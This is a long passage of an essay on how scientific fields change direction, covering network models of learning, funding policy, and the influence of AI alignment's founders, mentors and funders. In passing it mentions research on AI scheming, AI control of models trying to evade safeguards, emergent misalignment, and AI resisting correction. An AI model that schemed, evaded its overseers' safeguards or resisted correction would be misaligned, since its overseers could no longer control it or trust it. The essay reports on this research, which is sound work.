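| Farid | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Grace | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Hugo | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

If all four share their results, they see nine successes and eleven failures. This divides everyone's odds by 1.5² = 2.25. Ellen and Grace drop below 0.5, so the group gives up the better drug after one round.

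In the last column the doctors form a ring, where Ellen and Grace each talk to Farid and Hugo but not to each other. Grace never hears about Ellen's bad luck and keeps prescribing B. If Grace sees six successes in each of the next two rounds, Farid and Hugo will rise to 0.60 and switch to B. If they then get six successes each, Ellen will return to 0.65, and all four will be using the better drug.

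Stubbornness can have the same effect as ignorance. Suppose all four doctors share everything, but Grace starts at 0.90. Ellen's results lower her only to 0.80, so she keeps using B and her colleagues keep learning from her results. An observer might fairly call Grace dogmatic, since she has seen the same evidence as everyone else and is the only one still using B, but the group needs her to keep using it.

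Zollman found that groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better option. Strong initial beliefs could also protect a well-connected group from settling on the worse option. But groups with both strong initial beliefs and few connections failed to agree at all. The benefit comes from transient diversity, which means keeping both options in use long enough to test them properly and then dropping the worse one.

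His historical example is the stomach ulcer. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of more than 1,000 patients, but he had used a stain that does not show *Helicobacter pylori* well. Research on a bacterial cause largely stopped until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it around 1980. They later won a Nobel Prize for showing that *H. pylori* causes most ulcers. *Rethinking the History of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) re-examined the case and its relevance to models of this kind. If most researchers had already lost interest in bacteria before 1954, Palmer's study could not have been what persuaded them, and the case would be a poor illustration.

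The model's result also depends heavily on the parameter values. Zollman set B's success rate at 0.501, almost the same as A's. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with rates of up to 0.7, groups of 4 to 100 people and batches of up to 6,000 trials. Limiting communication improved accuracy only when the group was small, the batches were small and the two options were nearly equal, and otherwise it only slowed learning.

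Larger batches of patients would help the four doctors too. B has about a 17 percent chance of succeeding less than half the time with ten patients, but under a 2 percent chance with a hundred. Where researchers can run bigger studies, doing so protects against bad luck better than keeping people stubborn or uninformed.

Whether stubbornness helps also depends on which option the stubborn person defends. Grace helps because she defends an option that others have dropped, and so produces evidence that nobody else would. A stubborn supporter of drug A produces nothing new and only delays the switch. The model is therefore a good defence of the few people who kept working on neural networks in 2005, but a much weaker one of senior figures who defend an approach that most of their field already uses.

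### A model in which deaths help

The simulation in *Social Effects in Science* (Martins, 2009) supports Planck. In it, 1,024 scientists on a square grid, each with four neighbours, choose between two theories. Whenever a scientist sees which theory a neighbour favours, their own opinion moves one step toward that theory. A scientist who has had fifty contacts with supporters of the worse theory may therefore be fifty steps from changing sides.

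Some of the scientists also do experiments, which always favour the better theory. On each occasion, an experimenter learns from an experiment with probability ρ and otherwise from a neighbour. When nobody died, groups of non-experimenters kept supporting the worse theory indefinitely, unless about half of all the scientists did experiments. Members of these groups had neighbours who agreed with them, and each contact hardened their views.

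Martins then added random deaths to the model, with newcomers replacing the scientists who died. Each newcomer was likely to favour whichever theory was more popular, but held that opinion so weakly that one contact could change it. With this change, the better theory could take over the whole community even when only 1 percent of scientists supported it at the start.

This worked only if experimenters gave their own results enough weight. Consider an experimenter with one neighbour who supports the better theory and three who oppose it. On average, each contact moves this person towards the better theory by

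ρ + (1 − ρ) × (1 − 3) / 4 = (3ρ − 1) / 2

steps. The movement is positive only if ρ is above one third, and the simulations changed at about that point. Below it, the better theory never spread, however quickly scientists were replaced, and in some runs its few supporters gave it up.

The two models lead to different conclusions about stubborn people mainly because they differ in where evidence comes from. In Martins's simulation, experiments favour the better theory whatever the experimenter believes, so nothing is lost when a veteran dies. In Zollman's model, evidence about a method comes only from people who still use it. If Grace retired after the first round and a newcomer with typical opinions took her place, drug B would fall out of use. Turnover is therefore safer when evidence for a neglected idea will keep arriving without its veteran supporters.

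Even in Martins's simulation, researchers' deaths help only because newcomers are easy to persuade. In Akerlof and Michaillat's model, newcomers never change sides, so retirement does not favour the better paradigm. The simulated veterans in Martins's work are also probably too rigid. They treat every contact with the same neighbour as fresh evidence, and they are far harder to convert than the geologists who accepted that continents move.

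### Retirement rules and term limits

Compulsory retirement is the most direct way to speed up turnover, but it would remove the oldest scientists, and work by outsiders did not detectably increase after the deaths of stars aged 61 or over. The end of compulsory retirement at American universities in 1994 also had no clear effect on what scientists cited. Retirement frees posts and salaries for younger people, but whether they bring a different approach depends on who appoints them, and the German departments that had lost their best scientists appointed worse ones.

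Limits on how long someone can sit on a grant panel or edit a journal would do less harm, because the person could carry on doing research. The evidence on whether such limits would redirect a field is indirect and not very encouraging. Very few of the star scientists who died had held such posts, and editors' tastes explain little of what leading biomedical journals publish. Rotation also draws replacements from the same field, so if nine in ten qualified reviewers prefer the dominant approach, a new panel will, on average, prefer it as much as the old one did.

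Still, rotation could occasionally give a minority approach a sympathetic reviewer. Suppose one reviewer in ten favours the approach and a funder picks ten reviewers at random. The chance that none of them favours it is 35 percent (0.9¹⁰), and a permanent panel without a supporter would shut it out for good. The chance that three successive panels all lack a supporter is only about 4 percent. But one supporter may not be enough to win a grant, especially since reviewers tend to respond more strongly to criticism from others than to praise.

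### Money for newcomers and rival approaches

The NIH has tried to help newcomers without removing anyone. In 2008, scientists receiving their first major independent grant from the agency were 43 years old on average. According to Scientific American's *How to fix science*, the NIH began requiring in 2009 that first-time applicants succeed as often as experienced ones. This may have left fewer grants for mid-career researchers, so in 2017 the agency switched to reserving 400 new grants a year for early-career scientists and for more established ones at risk of losing their funding.

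Both policies affect who gets the money, but neither requires a new idea. A 38-year-old who continues her adviser's programme counts as a success under either rule. Packalen and Bhattacharya found that early-career researchers are somewhat more likely to try new ideas, so the grants may have shifted research a little. But if the same panels judge the proposals by the same standards, applicants have good reason to stay close to the prevailing approach. A fair test would compare the topics and methods of new investigators who narrowly won a reserved grant with those of applicants who narrowly missed one.

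Funders can also change what they reward. Since 2004 the NIH has awarded a small number of grants for "high risk, high reward" research. Michael Lauer, who oversaw such programmes there, told Scientific American that he would go further and replace the system of small individual grants with larger, longer ones. He argued that reviewers are biased against novelty, and that scientists cannot honestly predict what they will be doing in five years.

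Some evidence supports this approach. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute gives its investigators long-term support and tolerates early failure. Waldinger cites a 2011 study by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, which found that these grants made scientists more likely to publish high-impact papers. A high-impact paper can still belong to the dominant approach, but a scientist whose funding will continue after a failed first attempt has less reason to choose a safe topic.

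Funding a rival approach directly is the remedy that best fits Zollman's model. It keeps a second option in use without relying on anyone's stubbornness, and everyone can still share results. The closest real example is a scheme in Alzheimer's research that funded treatments targeting neither amyloid nor tau. The drugs in trials did become more varied, but rising budgets and failed amyloid trials may explain that equally well.

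A funder that supports a rival approach also has to decide when to stop. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that measures to preserve diversity can delay agreement on a theory that works. In medicine, such a delay means some patients keep receiving the worse treatment. Funders could limit this risk by agreeing in advance with both camps on which results would end support for either approach.

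## Do the founders of AI alignment still shape what newcomers work on?

The founders of AI alignment still shape what newcomers work on, mainly through the problems they named, the people they trained and the companies they helped to build. Their personal authority seems to matter less. AI companies now employ so many alignment researchers that a newcomer's topic probably depends more on what those companies need than on what any founder thinks. The evidence is much weaker than in the life sciences, because nobody seems to have studied alignment the way Azoulay and colleagues studied biomedicine. Most of it is testimony from people in or near the field, many of whom have a stake in the answer.

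### Three founders and their agendas

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about 25 years ago. Many prominent researchers say his writing helped draw them into the field, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. MIRI became known for agent foundations, which is mathematical and conceptual research on idealised agents. One question in this research is whether a system that rewrites its own code can be sure of keeping its goals. MIRI's researchers reasoned that if nobody can answer that for a simple imaginary agent, nobody will be able to check it in a real one.

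Paul Christiano wrote several papers on agent foundations before he set out a rival programme, prosaic alignment, in 2016. He thought people might build human-level general AI in a way that "doesn't reveal any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence". In that case, researchers could start work straight away on aligning existing machine-learning methods. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that much of what followed was a mistake. But he thinks Christiano was right about this, and right to predict that AI would improve more gradually than Yudkowsky expected.

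The best-known product of Christiano's programme is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to turn a raw language model into a helpful assistant. People compare pairs of answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score, r. It treats the chance that a person will prefer answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

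If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that people choose A is 50 percent, and if A leads by one point, it is about 73 percent. If people choose A nine times out of ten, training pushes A's lead towards 2.2 points. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

A model trained this way learns to produce answers that people rate highly, which may not be true or safe. Christiano and others therefore justified RLHF as a first step towards scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. Christiano proposed iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard question among several AI assistants, a new AI learns to imitate the whole team, and copies of the new AI become the assistants in the next round. Yudkowsky objected that this hides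 the hard part of the problem in the way the assistants interact.

Chris Olah did more than anyone else to establish mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal parts. Researchers look for the parts that respond to a particular concept, then trace how the network combines them. Ngo recalls that most machine-learning researchers had been treating networks as black boxes.

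These founders belonged to a small circle. Christiano and Olah co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with Dario Amodei, its lead author, and Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic. A newcomer who joins Anthropic to work on interpretability may be following Olah, the company or both.

### Mentors and their fellows

Many newcomers enter the field through MATS, a fellowship that pairs early-career researchers with mentors in Berkeley and London. MATS reports that 75 percent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Fellows apply to streams, each organised around a mentor's research agenda, and MATS compares this to applying to PhD supervisors. In Akerlof and Michaillat's model of tenure, students adopt their adviser's paradigm for life. MATS fellows spend only a few months with a mentor, but during that time they are choosing a research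 direction.

The programme's pages for *Summer 2022*, *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026* show how quickly it has grown.

| Summer cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The average mentor guided about 14 percent of the MATS cohort in 2022 and about 1 percent in 2026. No single person can now set the direction of a cohort, though some mentors reach far more people than others. Neel Nanda, who worked on Olah's team at Anthropic before moving to Google DeepMind, has supervised about 60 fellows.

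The programme still includes all three of the early agendas. In summer 2026 Nanda offered a stream on interpretability, and Abram Demski, formerly of MIRI, offered one on agent foundations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, also took fellows with a strong mathematical background that summer. But the companies have become more prominent. In 2022 MATS named OpenAI, ARC, MIRI, EleutherAI and Aligned AI as sources of mentors. For the cohort that finished on 4 December 2026, MATS's *Autumn 2026* names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and ARC. Both lists are only examples, but three of the five organisations on the newer list build the most advanced AI models, compared with one in 2022.

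One large MATS stream in summer 2026 began with a session, run by Anthropic, where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere pitched projects. Fellows had about a week to try projects before stating their preferences. MATS says that people in this stream often go on to long-term jobs at places such as Anthropic, Redwood and OpenAI, so fellows choose freely, but among projects proposed largely by people who may later hire them.

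The programme's organisers also influence which topics are available. MATS describes a "chain of trust" in which advisers select mentors, mentors select fellows, and fellows often select their own projects. After the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS planned to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance" and to set up an advisory board for choosing mentors. A commenter on MATS's retrospective said that the fellows' interests reflected how the programme had selected them. Interpretability's popularity among fellows was therefore weak evidence that newcomers had independently judged it the best approach.

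About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, according to MATS (2026), and roughly one in eighteen got a place. MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time; previously, each stream had reviewed its own. This may make it harder for mentors to admit only people who already share their views, although applicants still apply to particular streams later in the process.

### Funders, employers and forums

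Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest of the philanthropic funders most closely tied to the field. Between January 2024 and late 2025, it gave more than $205 million, or roughly $100 million a year, to groups "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer. The money went to non-profits, universities and individual researchers. Transformer also reports that many of the training programmes get funding from a small circle of donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

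The $205 million total does not show what share of alignment funding comes from Coefficient Giving. Companies pay for their own safety teams, and Arb Research, which publishes an annual review of technical AI safety, does not compile public funding figures. Its 2025 review estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on improving models' behaviour through further training. If each cost a company an illustrative $300,000 a year, that work alone would cost $150 million. Coefficient Giving may therefore dominate independent research while paying for only a minority of the field.

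Coefficient Giving funds both Arb's review and Transformer, whose article criticises the field Coefficient supports. This shows how widely Coefficient's funding extends, but also that accepting it does not prevent all criticism.

Companies influence research through what they let people publish as well as whom they hire. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications. Researchers would avoid projects they expected to have trouble getting cleared. In a comment on Ngo's post, someone who joined DeepMind's communications and policy organisation in 2018 recalled that the company coached researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as alarmism, and that it took months of internal lobbying to relax this. The commenter attributed the early resistance to middle managers who lacked the technical background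 to take the risk seriously.

Researchers who work outside the mainstream can also miss out on money and recognition. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, wrote in the same discussion that in 2023 his group had ideas for getting more out of language models but didn't publish them because they might speed up AI. The group worked on theory instead and had trouble keeping staff and raising money, although its funding has grown since 2026. Kulveit believes the other choice would have made its members richer and better known. Nobody can check that, but the incentive he describes would exist whatever Yudkowsky or Christiano thought.

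Introductory courses give a few people unusual influence over what newcomers read first. Ngo designed the curriculum of AGI Safety Fundamentals, one of the most widely used, and plans to release another that approaches alignment through the philosophy of science. A reading list can make some problems seem central and others optional. But it is weak evidence of what students do next, when they need a mentor, a grant or a job.

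Much of the field's discussion takes place on LessWrong, an online forum, and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Transformer reports that people who want to join the Alignment Forum must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and that a job in alignment is not enough. On LessWrong, votes from well-regarded users count for more, so established members have more influence over which posts people see. Ngo nevertheless considers the site fairly open to good writing by unknown people, and mentions a known author who tested this by posting under another name.

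### Where the work is now

In a 2025 review, Arb Research sorted the field into about 70 research agendas, which gives a rough idea of its variety.

| Type of research | Approximate number of agendas |
|---|---|
| Training, data, safeguards and behaviour of current models | 21 |
| Looking inside models | 14 |
| Tests of capabilities and behaviour | 11 |
| Theory, including agent foundations | 9 |
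| Groups of AIs, and whose values AI should follow | 6 |
| Using AI to supervise or explain AI | 5 |
| New designs meant to be safe from the start | 3 |

On this count, about one agenda in eight is theoretical. But the table counts kinds of work, not the people doing them. The estimate of more than 500 posts covers only "iterative alignment", an entry in the first row that Arb Research describes as enormous and leaderless. Without similar estimates for the other agendas, nobody can calculate each one's share of the workforce. Still, it seems safe to say that people are much more concentrated than the range of agendas suggests.

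Arb also describes the agendas as "less charisma-based", but in a list of changes to its own system of categories. The reviewers may have grouped the same work by method instead of by leader, so the remark may not mean that leading figures matter less than they did.

The founders' influence is easier to see in the problems that researchers say they are trying to solve. Arb labels many agendas with what it calls orthodox alignment problems, including that human values are fragile and hard to specify, and that a capable AI would naturally resist correction. Yudkowsky and MIRI made both ideas prominent, and the labels now appear beside methods that MIRI did not invent. Arb's reviewers added the labels, so they do not prove that the researchers think in the same terms, but they suggest that researchers can keep working on a founder's problems after interest in the founder's methods fades.

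### Did people keep quiet about the leaders?

Ngo argues that alignment researchers had an "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people" and habitually assumed that everyone meant well. As a result, he says, they let companies present work that made AI more capable as work that made it safer. This fear differs from respect for a founder's ideas. His main examples of people given the benefit of the doubt are Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and to a lesser extent Amodei, who were powerful because they ran companies.

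Ngo's most persuasive evidence comes from his own behaviour. He recently reread a post by Adam Shimi on researchers' reluctance to criticise AI companies and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did so because he was afraid that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. This is one person's memory of his own motives, but he had no need to make such an embarrassing admission.

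Ngo's case against Christiano is less direct. He found no public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's time there, only an endorsement of its safety team. When Christiano's predictions about AI came true, people took this as support for OpenAI's strategy. Ngo says they were in effect deferring to a good forecaster on a question that his forecasts did not settle. Ngo also accepts that he and most other alignment researchers at OpenAI did no better. As he understands it, Christiano opposed the rapid scaling of language models internally, so his public silence did not mean he agreed.

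Christiano has defended his work on RLHF, arguing in one passage Ngo quotes that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. Ngo replies that in OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of a small model trained with human feedback to those of a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. Beth Barnes, the founder of the testing organisation METR, pointed out that the small model had probably adapted to the tastes of the people judging it. That makes the comparison a poor guide to how much RLHF helped ordinary users, so it does not refute Christiano's argument.

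Christiano's other argument, about what researchers call an overhang, is that if they had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once they caught up. Ngo finds this too convenient, because people in the field have used similar reasoning to justify speeding up almost every part of AI development. He prefers the simpler assumption that work done earlier leaves more time to build on it. He seems to have the better case here. Even the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, who found most of Christiano's arguments sound, replied to the post that those about overhangs looked "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

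Christiano also defended RLHF as the right place to start. Suppose a team tests debate, a method in which two AIs argue and a person picks the winner. If the team hadn't first studied plain human feedback, it couldn't tell whether any improvement came from the debating or just from the human judgements. This is a good scientific reason for the early work, and it doesn't depend on Christiano's reputation. It is less helpful for deciding whether companies should have put RLHF into products so quickly.

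Other reports suggest that deference goes beyond company leaders. *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* draws on interviews with 17 experts, four of whom said that many people in AI safety do not think for themselves enough. The interviewer asked an open question about mistakes, so the other thirteen may or may not have agreed.

A commenter on Ngo's post gave a more specific example, AI control, which looks for ways to get useful work from an AI even if it is trying to evade its safeguards. Researchers at what appears to be Redwood Research developed this work, and the commenter thought that many junior people wasted their time copying it without understanding the particular reasons behind it. The commenter said short programmes and small grants made this worse by pushing people to start experiments almost immediately, when they might have spent six weeks reading and thinking.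 On this account, newcomers copied the senior researchers because nobody had set out an overall plan, even though the senior researchers did not want followers.

The discussion also shows that deference has limits, since people criticised Christiano, Amodei, Altman and Ngo by name. They also disagreed about who has prestige. One commenter complained that the community admires people from AI companies and ignores theorists such as Scott Garrabrant. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that among the people around him, working at one of these companies damages a person's reputation, while Garrabrant is very well respected. A newcomer would learn to follow different people depending on which group they learned from.

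### The charge of insularity

Academics have made a related complaint, that alignment researchers listen mainly to one another. Researchers in natural language processing, the older academic study of language and computers, told the publication Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore their conferences and reinvent existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in the subject "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". Hendrycks has worked on a competing approach, so he is not neutral, but his explanation is plausible. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe made a similar point more lightly in a 2024 paper on why academics were joining in: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients."

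Insularity could affect conclusions as well as topics. A 2025 paper compared research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts fifty years ago to teach language to apes. It noted that most of the papers on scheming were written by a small, overlapping group of people who already expected very powerful AI soon. Duede and Evans's warning about laboratories with shared methods applies here, since agreement within such a group provides less evidence than it seems to. The critics wanted stricter tests because they took the risk of scheming seriously.

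Alignment researchers have reasons to stay outside academia. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Academics also contributed to the separation. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said that most of them dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently, and Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. Professors' unwillingness to supervise alignment research helps explain why people built their own forums and training programmes.

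But that explanation works less well now that alignment is a popular subject in computer science departments. In 2023, Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish at mainstream conferences, and some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Such a group comes close to the definition of an invisible college, and it resembles the tightly knit subfields that outsiders seemed less likely to enter after a star scientist died. The complaint about closed institutions is therefore well supported, but it is much less clear whether those institutions have led the field to wrong answers.

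### Changes of course from inside

Agent foundations lost ground to prosaic alignment while Yudkowsky and his colleagues were still active, which suggests that founders cannot keep a field on their preferred approach. MIRI later changed its own mission. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, defending MIRI's early approach in *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?*, said that researchers at the time had no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. Once they did, many of them moved to experiments. Work on agent foundations continues, however, and Ngo, who started out in very different work, now thinks it is making some of the field's most important progress.

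Mechanistic interpretability has changed direction too. In late 2025 Google DeepMind announced that it was pulling back from some of this work, Transformer reported. Neel Nanda, who leads its interpretability team, now describes his approach as pragmatic. Arb Research lists pragmatic interpretability as a separate agenda that applies simple tools to urgent safety problems and does not aim for a complete account of how a model works. Fellows in Nanda's MATS stream may study a model's internals or read its written reasoning, depending on the problem.

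Nanda's change of mind probably spread faster because he had so many students. A mentor's influence can therefore speed up a change as well as delay one. That influence becomes an obstacle only when the mentor is wrong and won't reconsider, or when students can't find anyone who teaches an alternative.

Much of the later work in Olah's tradition starts from the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron must help to represent several unrelated ones. To separate them, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the neurons' activity as a sum of concepts:

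x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of neuron activations, each d is the pattern for one concept, and each f is how strongly that concept is present. Training keeps most f values at or near zero. Suppose two neurons represent three concepts, with the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). If both neurons read 0.7, the first two concepts could each be present at a strength of 0.7, or the third could be present alone at full strength. The autoencoder favours the second explanation because it uses fewer concepts.

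Ngo praises Olah's original work but not research on sparse autoencoders. In reply to Ngo, the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team wrote that many interpretability researchers consider their own field unhealthy, with a lot of shoddy work and illusory progress.

Olah is still active, and Nanda changed course after working on his team. This is evidence against the idea that a founder's presence stops people from questioning the founder's school. It is weaker evidence about outsiders, because Nanda already had enough standing to be heard. People already in the field were also largely responsible for the shift to neural networks after 2012.

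### People, employers or better models?

Christiano's programme helps separate the influence of a famous researcher from that of employers. He advocated both RLHF and iterated amplification, and around 2018 alignment researchers discussed amplification more than any other proposal for scalable oversight. If his prestige had been the main influence, both should have spread. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic soon used RLHF in their assistants, where it improved the products. Amplification had no such immediate use and did not catch on in the same way.

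Ngo goes further and says that, to a first approximation, the successor to RLHF never came. That is too strong, because Arb Research lists continuing work on debate and Anthropic has a scalable oversight team. The comparison is also imperfect, since amplification may have been a worse idea or harder to test. Still, it suggests that a company's needs determine which of a founder's ideas newcomers are most likely to encounter.

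The dates suggest that the availability of usable models also contributed to the shift to experiments. Christiano argued for prosaic alignment in 2016, but a commenter on *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* dates the general move to experiments to around 2021, after OpenAI had released GPT-3. That timing fits the arrival of capable language models better than Christiano's argument. The commenter added that some experiments could have been done sooner. Researchers at FAR AI, a non-profit, later showed how to trick a superhuman Go program into losing, and suitable programs had been available since about 2017. A lack of models therefore explains some of the delay, but habit or a preference for theory may explain the rest.

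One case suggests a larger role for individuals. DeepMind's leaders doubted that language alone could lead to general intelligence, and the company paid relatively little attention to OpenAI's first language models. Then Geoffrey Irving, who had worked with Christiano on RLHF, moved there from OpenAI and argued that language alone could be enough. In 2020 he helped to start DeepMind's first large language model. Ngo, who was at DeepMind shortly before this, and the journalist Sebastian Mallaby both credit Irving with the decisive influence. But GPT-3 appeared in the same year, so DeepMind's leaders might well have changed their minds without him.

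Funders' influence is the hardest to separate from the others, because funders support people whom senior researchers recommend, and those people then become mentors. Mentors' own influence could be tested better using the records with which MATS has studied how it selects fellows: application data from five cohorts, mentors' evaluations and alumni's publications. The test would compare applicants who narrowly won a place with a particular mentor to those who narrowly missed it and joined another stream. If the first group was still working on that mentor's agenda three years later and the second was not, the mentor would be the likely cause. If both groups had moved to whatever their employers were working on, the likely cause would be the employers.

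## What happened when leading figures left alignment organisations?

Most leading figures who left alignment organisations are still working, often on the same problems. A life scientist's death ends their work on a research problem as well as their role in the laboratory, but when an alignment researcher resigns, work on the agenda may continue at another organisation. In the four best-known cases, former colleagues seem to have carried on most of the work, usually somewhere else.

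### From OpenAI to Anthropic and ARC

In December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues to start a project that would probably focus more on research and less on products. Commenters on *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, an online discussion of the news, named eleven others who left around the same time, including Olah and Christiano. A later commenter said that 90 percent of the people in the discussion now worked for Anthropic.

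The researchers who left took several lines of research with them. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first $124 million in funding in May 2021, it listed its team's earlier work, which included interpretability, learning from human preferences and the study of how models improve with size. By May 2026 the company had around 3,000 employees, according to Palazzolo's *Anthropic*.

Work on human feedback also continued at OpenAI. When one commenter wondered what alignment research was left there, another replied that Jan Leike had just joined to lead the alignment team. Leike came from DeepMind, but he had co-written the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences with Christiano and Amodei, so he would have counted as a collaborator in the biomedical study. John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI from the beginning, was meanwhile leading WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. According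 to *What just happened?*, several researchers joined WebGPT because they saw it as alignment work, and ChatGPT inherited much of its code. The agenda flourished at OpenAI after its best-known advocates had left, probably because it improved the products.

Christiano moved further from his old subject. In April 2021 he announced that he was working full-time on ARC, a new non-profit "focused on intent alignment research" (Christiano, 2021, *Announcing the alignment research center*). ARC's current plan has little to do with human feedback (Winer, 2026, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*). Researchers would watch for structure forming inside a model during training, use it to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically, and train the model to lower that estimate.

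ARC's approach is attractive because ordinary testing misses rare failures. If a model fails once in a billion uses, a million random tests have about a 99.9 percent chance of finding nothing. ARC hopes to estimate the failure rate without having seen a failure, but nobody can yet do this for a powerful model.

ARC also started a project to test AI models, and that project became a separate organisation, METR. Christiano is no longer affiliated with METR, according to its page *Paul Christiano*. His departure from OpenAI thus led to two new lines of work, while others continued the old one.

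Paul Christiano has since regained a say at OpenAI. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, appointed him to its board and its Safety and Security Committee. By November he held both roles while running ARC, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). A commenter on his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* quoted an agreement with California's attorney general under which the committee can halt the release of a model, which is, at least on paper, a power few heads of research teams have.

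The same discussion shows that a living leader's influence is hard to judge. One commenter called Christiano's worldview "the single biggest influence" on the strategy of Constellation, an AI safety community in Berkeley. Another thought he had given up speaking publicly years earlier, when he went to work for the US government. A third often wondered what Christiano would think of new ideas and did not know whose posts to read instead.

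### MIRI drops its own agenda

MIRI's founders stayed but gave up its research agenda, which the researchers continued after leaving. MIRI had made agent foundations its focus in 2013 and added a programme with more engineering in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that the newer programme had "largely failed". According to MIRI (2024), it began to retreat from alignment research around then. By 2023 it had concluded that technical work was unlikely to succeed in time, and that policymakers and the public were more willing to listen than it had expected.

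MIRI's 2024 announcement of its new strategy put policy and communications ahead of research. It included a dissenting note from someone at MIRI who thought research was still the organisation's greater strength in the medium to long term.

The Agent Foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, no longer expected this type of work to produce significant results soon enough. Managers had considered keeping the researchers as an independent, separately funded group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided to part ways.

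The researchers lost time over the split. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. By August he had been out of a job for over a month and had no funding. Someone helping the team find a new home had at first drafted an open letter against the split. After talking to the researchers, this person decided that the team would be better off raising its own money than staying in an organisation that had little hope for its work.

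Demski, Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, all formerly of MIRI, have joined Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni at Resolution, a non-profit that launched in 2026. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that they will continue research in the spirit of the MIRI group. Their projects include a theory of what concepts are and better foundations for game theory.

Gillen shares much of the founders' pessimism. He thinks most AI safety work, including his own, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that slowing the race towards it matters more. He and MIRI's leaders mainly disagree about whether the theory is still worth doing in the meantime.

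The agenda therefore survived the founders' change of mind, which left the researchers without jobs and in need of a new funder. Resolution has a grant of up to $160 million from Coefficient Giving, its only funder so far, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. MIRI now publishes daily commentary on AI news. The coverage includes jobs, robots and privacy, in the hope of interesting readers who don't already worry about extinction, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026).

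### Oxford closes the Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to humanity's long-term prospects, including AI. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The university closed the institute in April 2024. This is the only one of the four cases in which an outside body made the decision.

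The institute covered ethics, forecasting and AI governance as well as technical alignment, and no single organisation took over all of this work. Much of it had already moved elsewhere. The institute's centre for AI governance became independent in 2021, and its founder, Allan Dafoe, went to DeepMind. Stuart Armstrong left to co-found Aligned AI, which supplied mentors to MATS in 2022.

Owain Evans, another former researcher there, now runs a non-profit called Truthful AI. His group helped discover that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways. Arb Research calls this a new agenda that "quickly led to a stream of exciting work". The agenda did not continue anything the institute was known for, so Evans opened a new direction after leaving.

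These people are among the easiest alumni to trace, so they probably make the succession look smoother than it was. A junior researcher who lost a post in 2024 and left the field would not appear on any list.

### The end of Superalignment

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to solve the alignment problem within four years. The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research itself. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded the team. As MIRI's newsletter reported, Leike said the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

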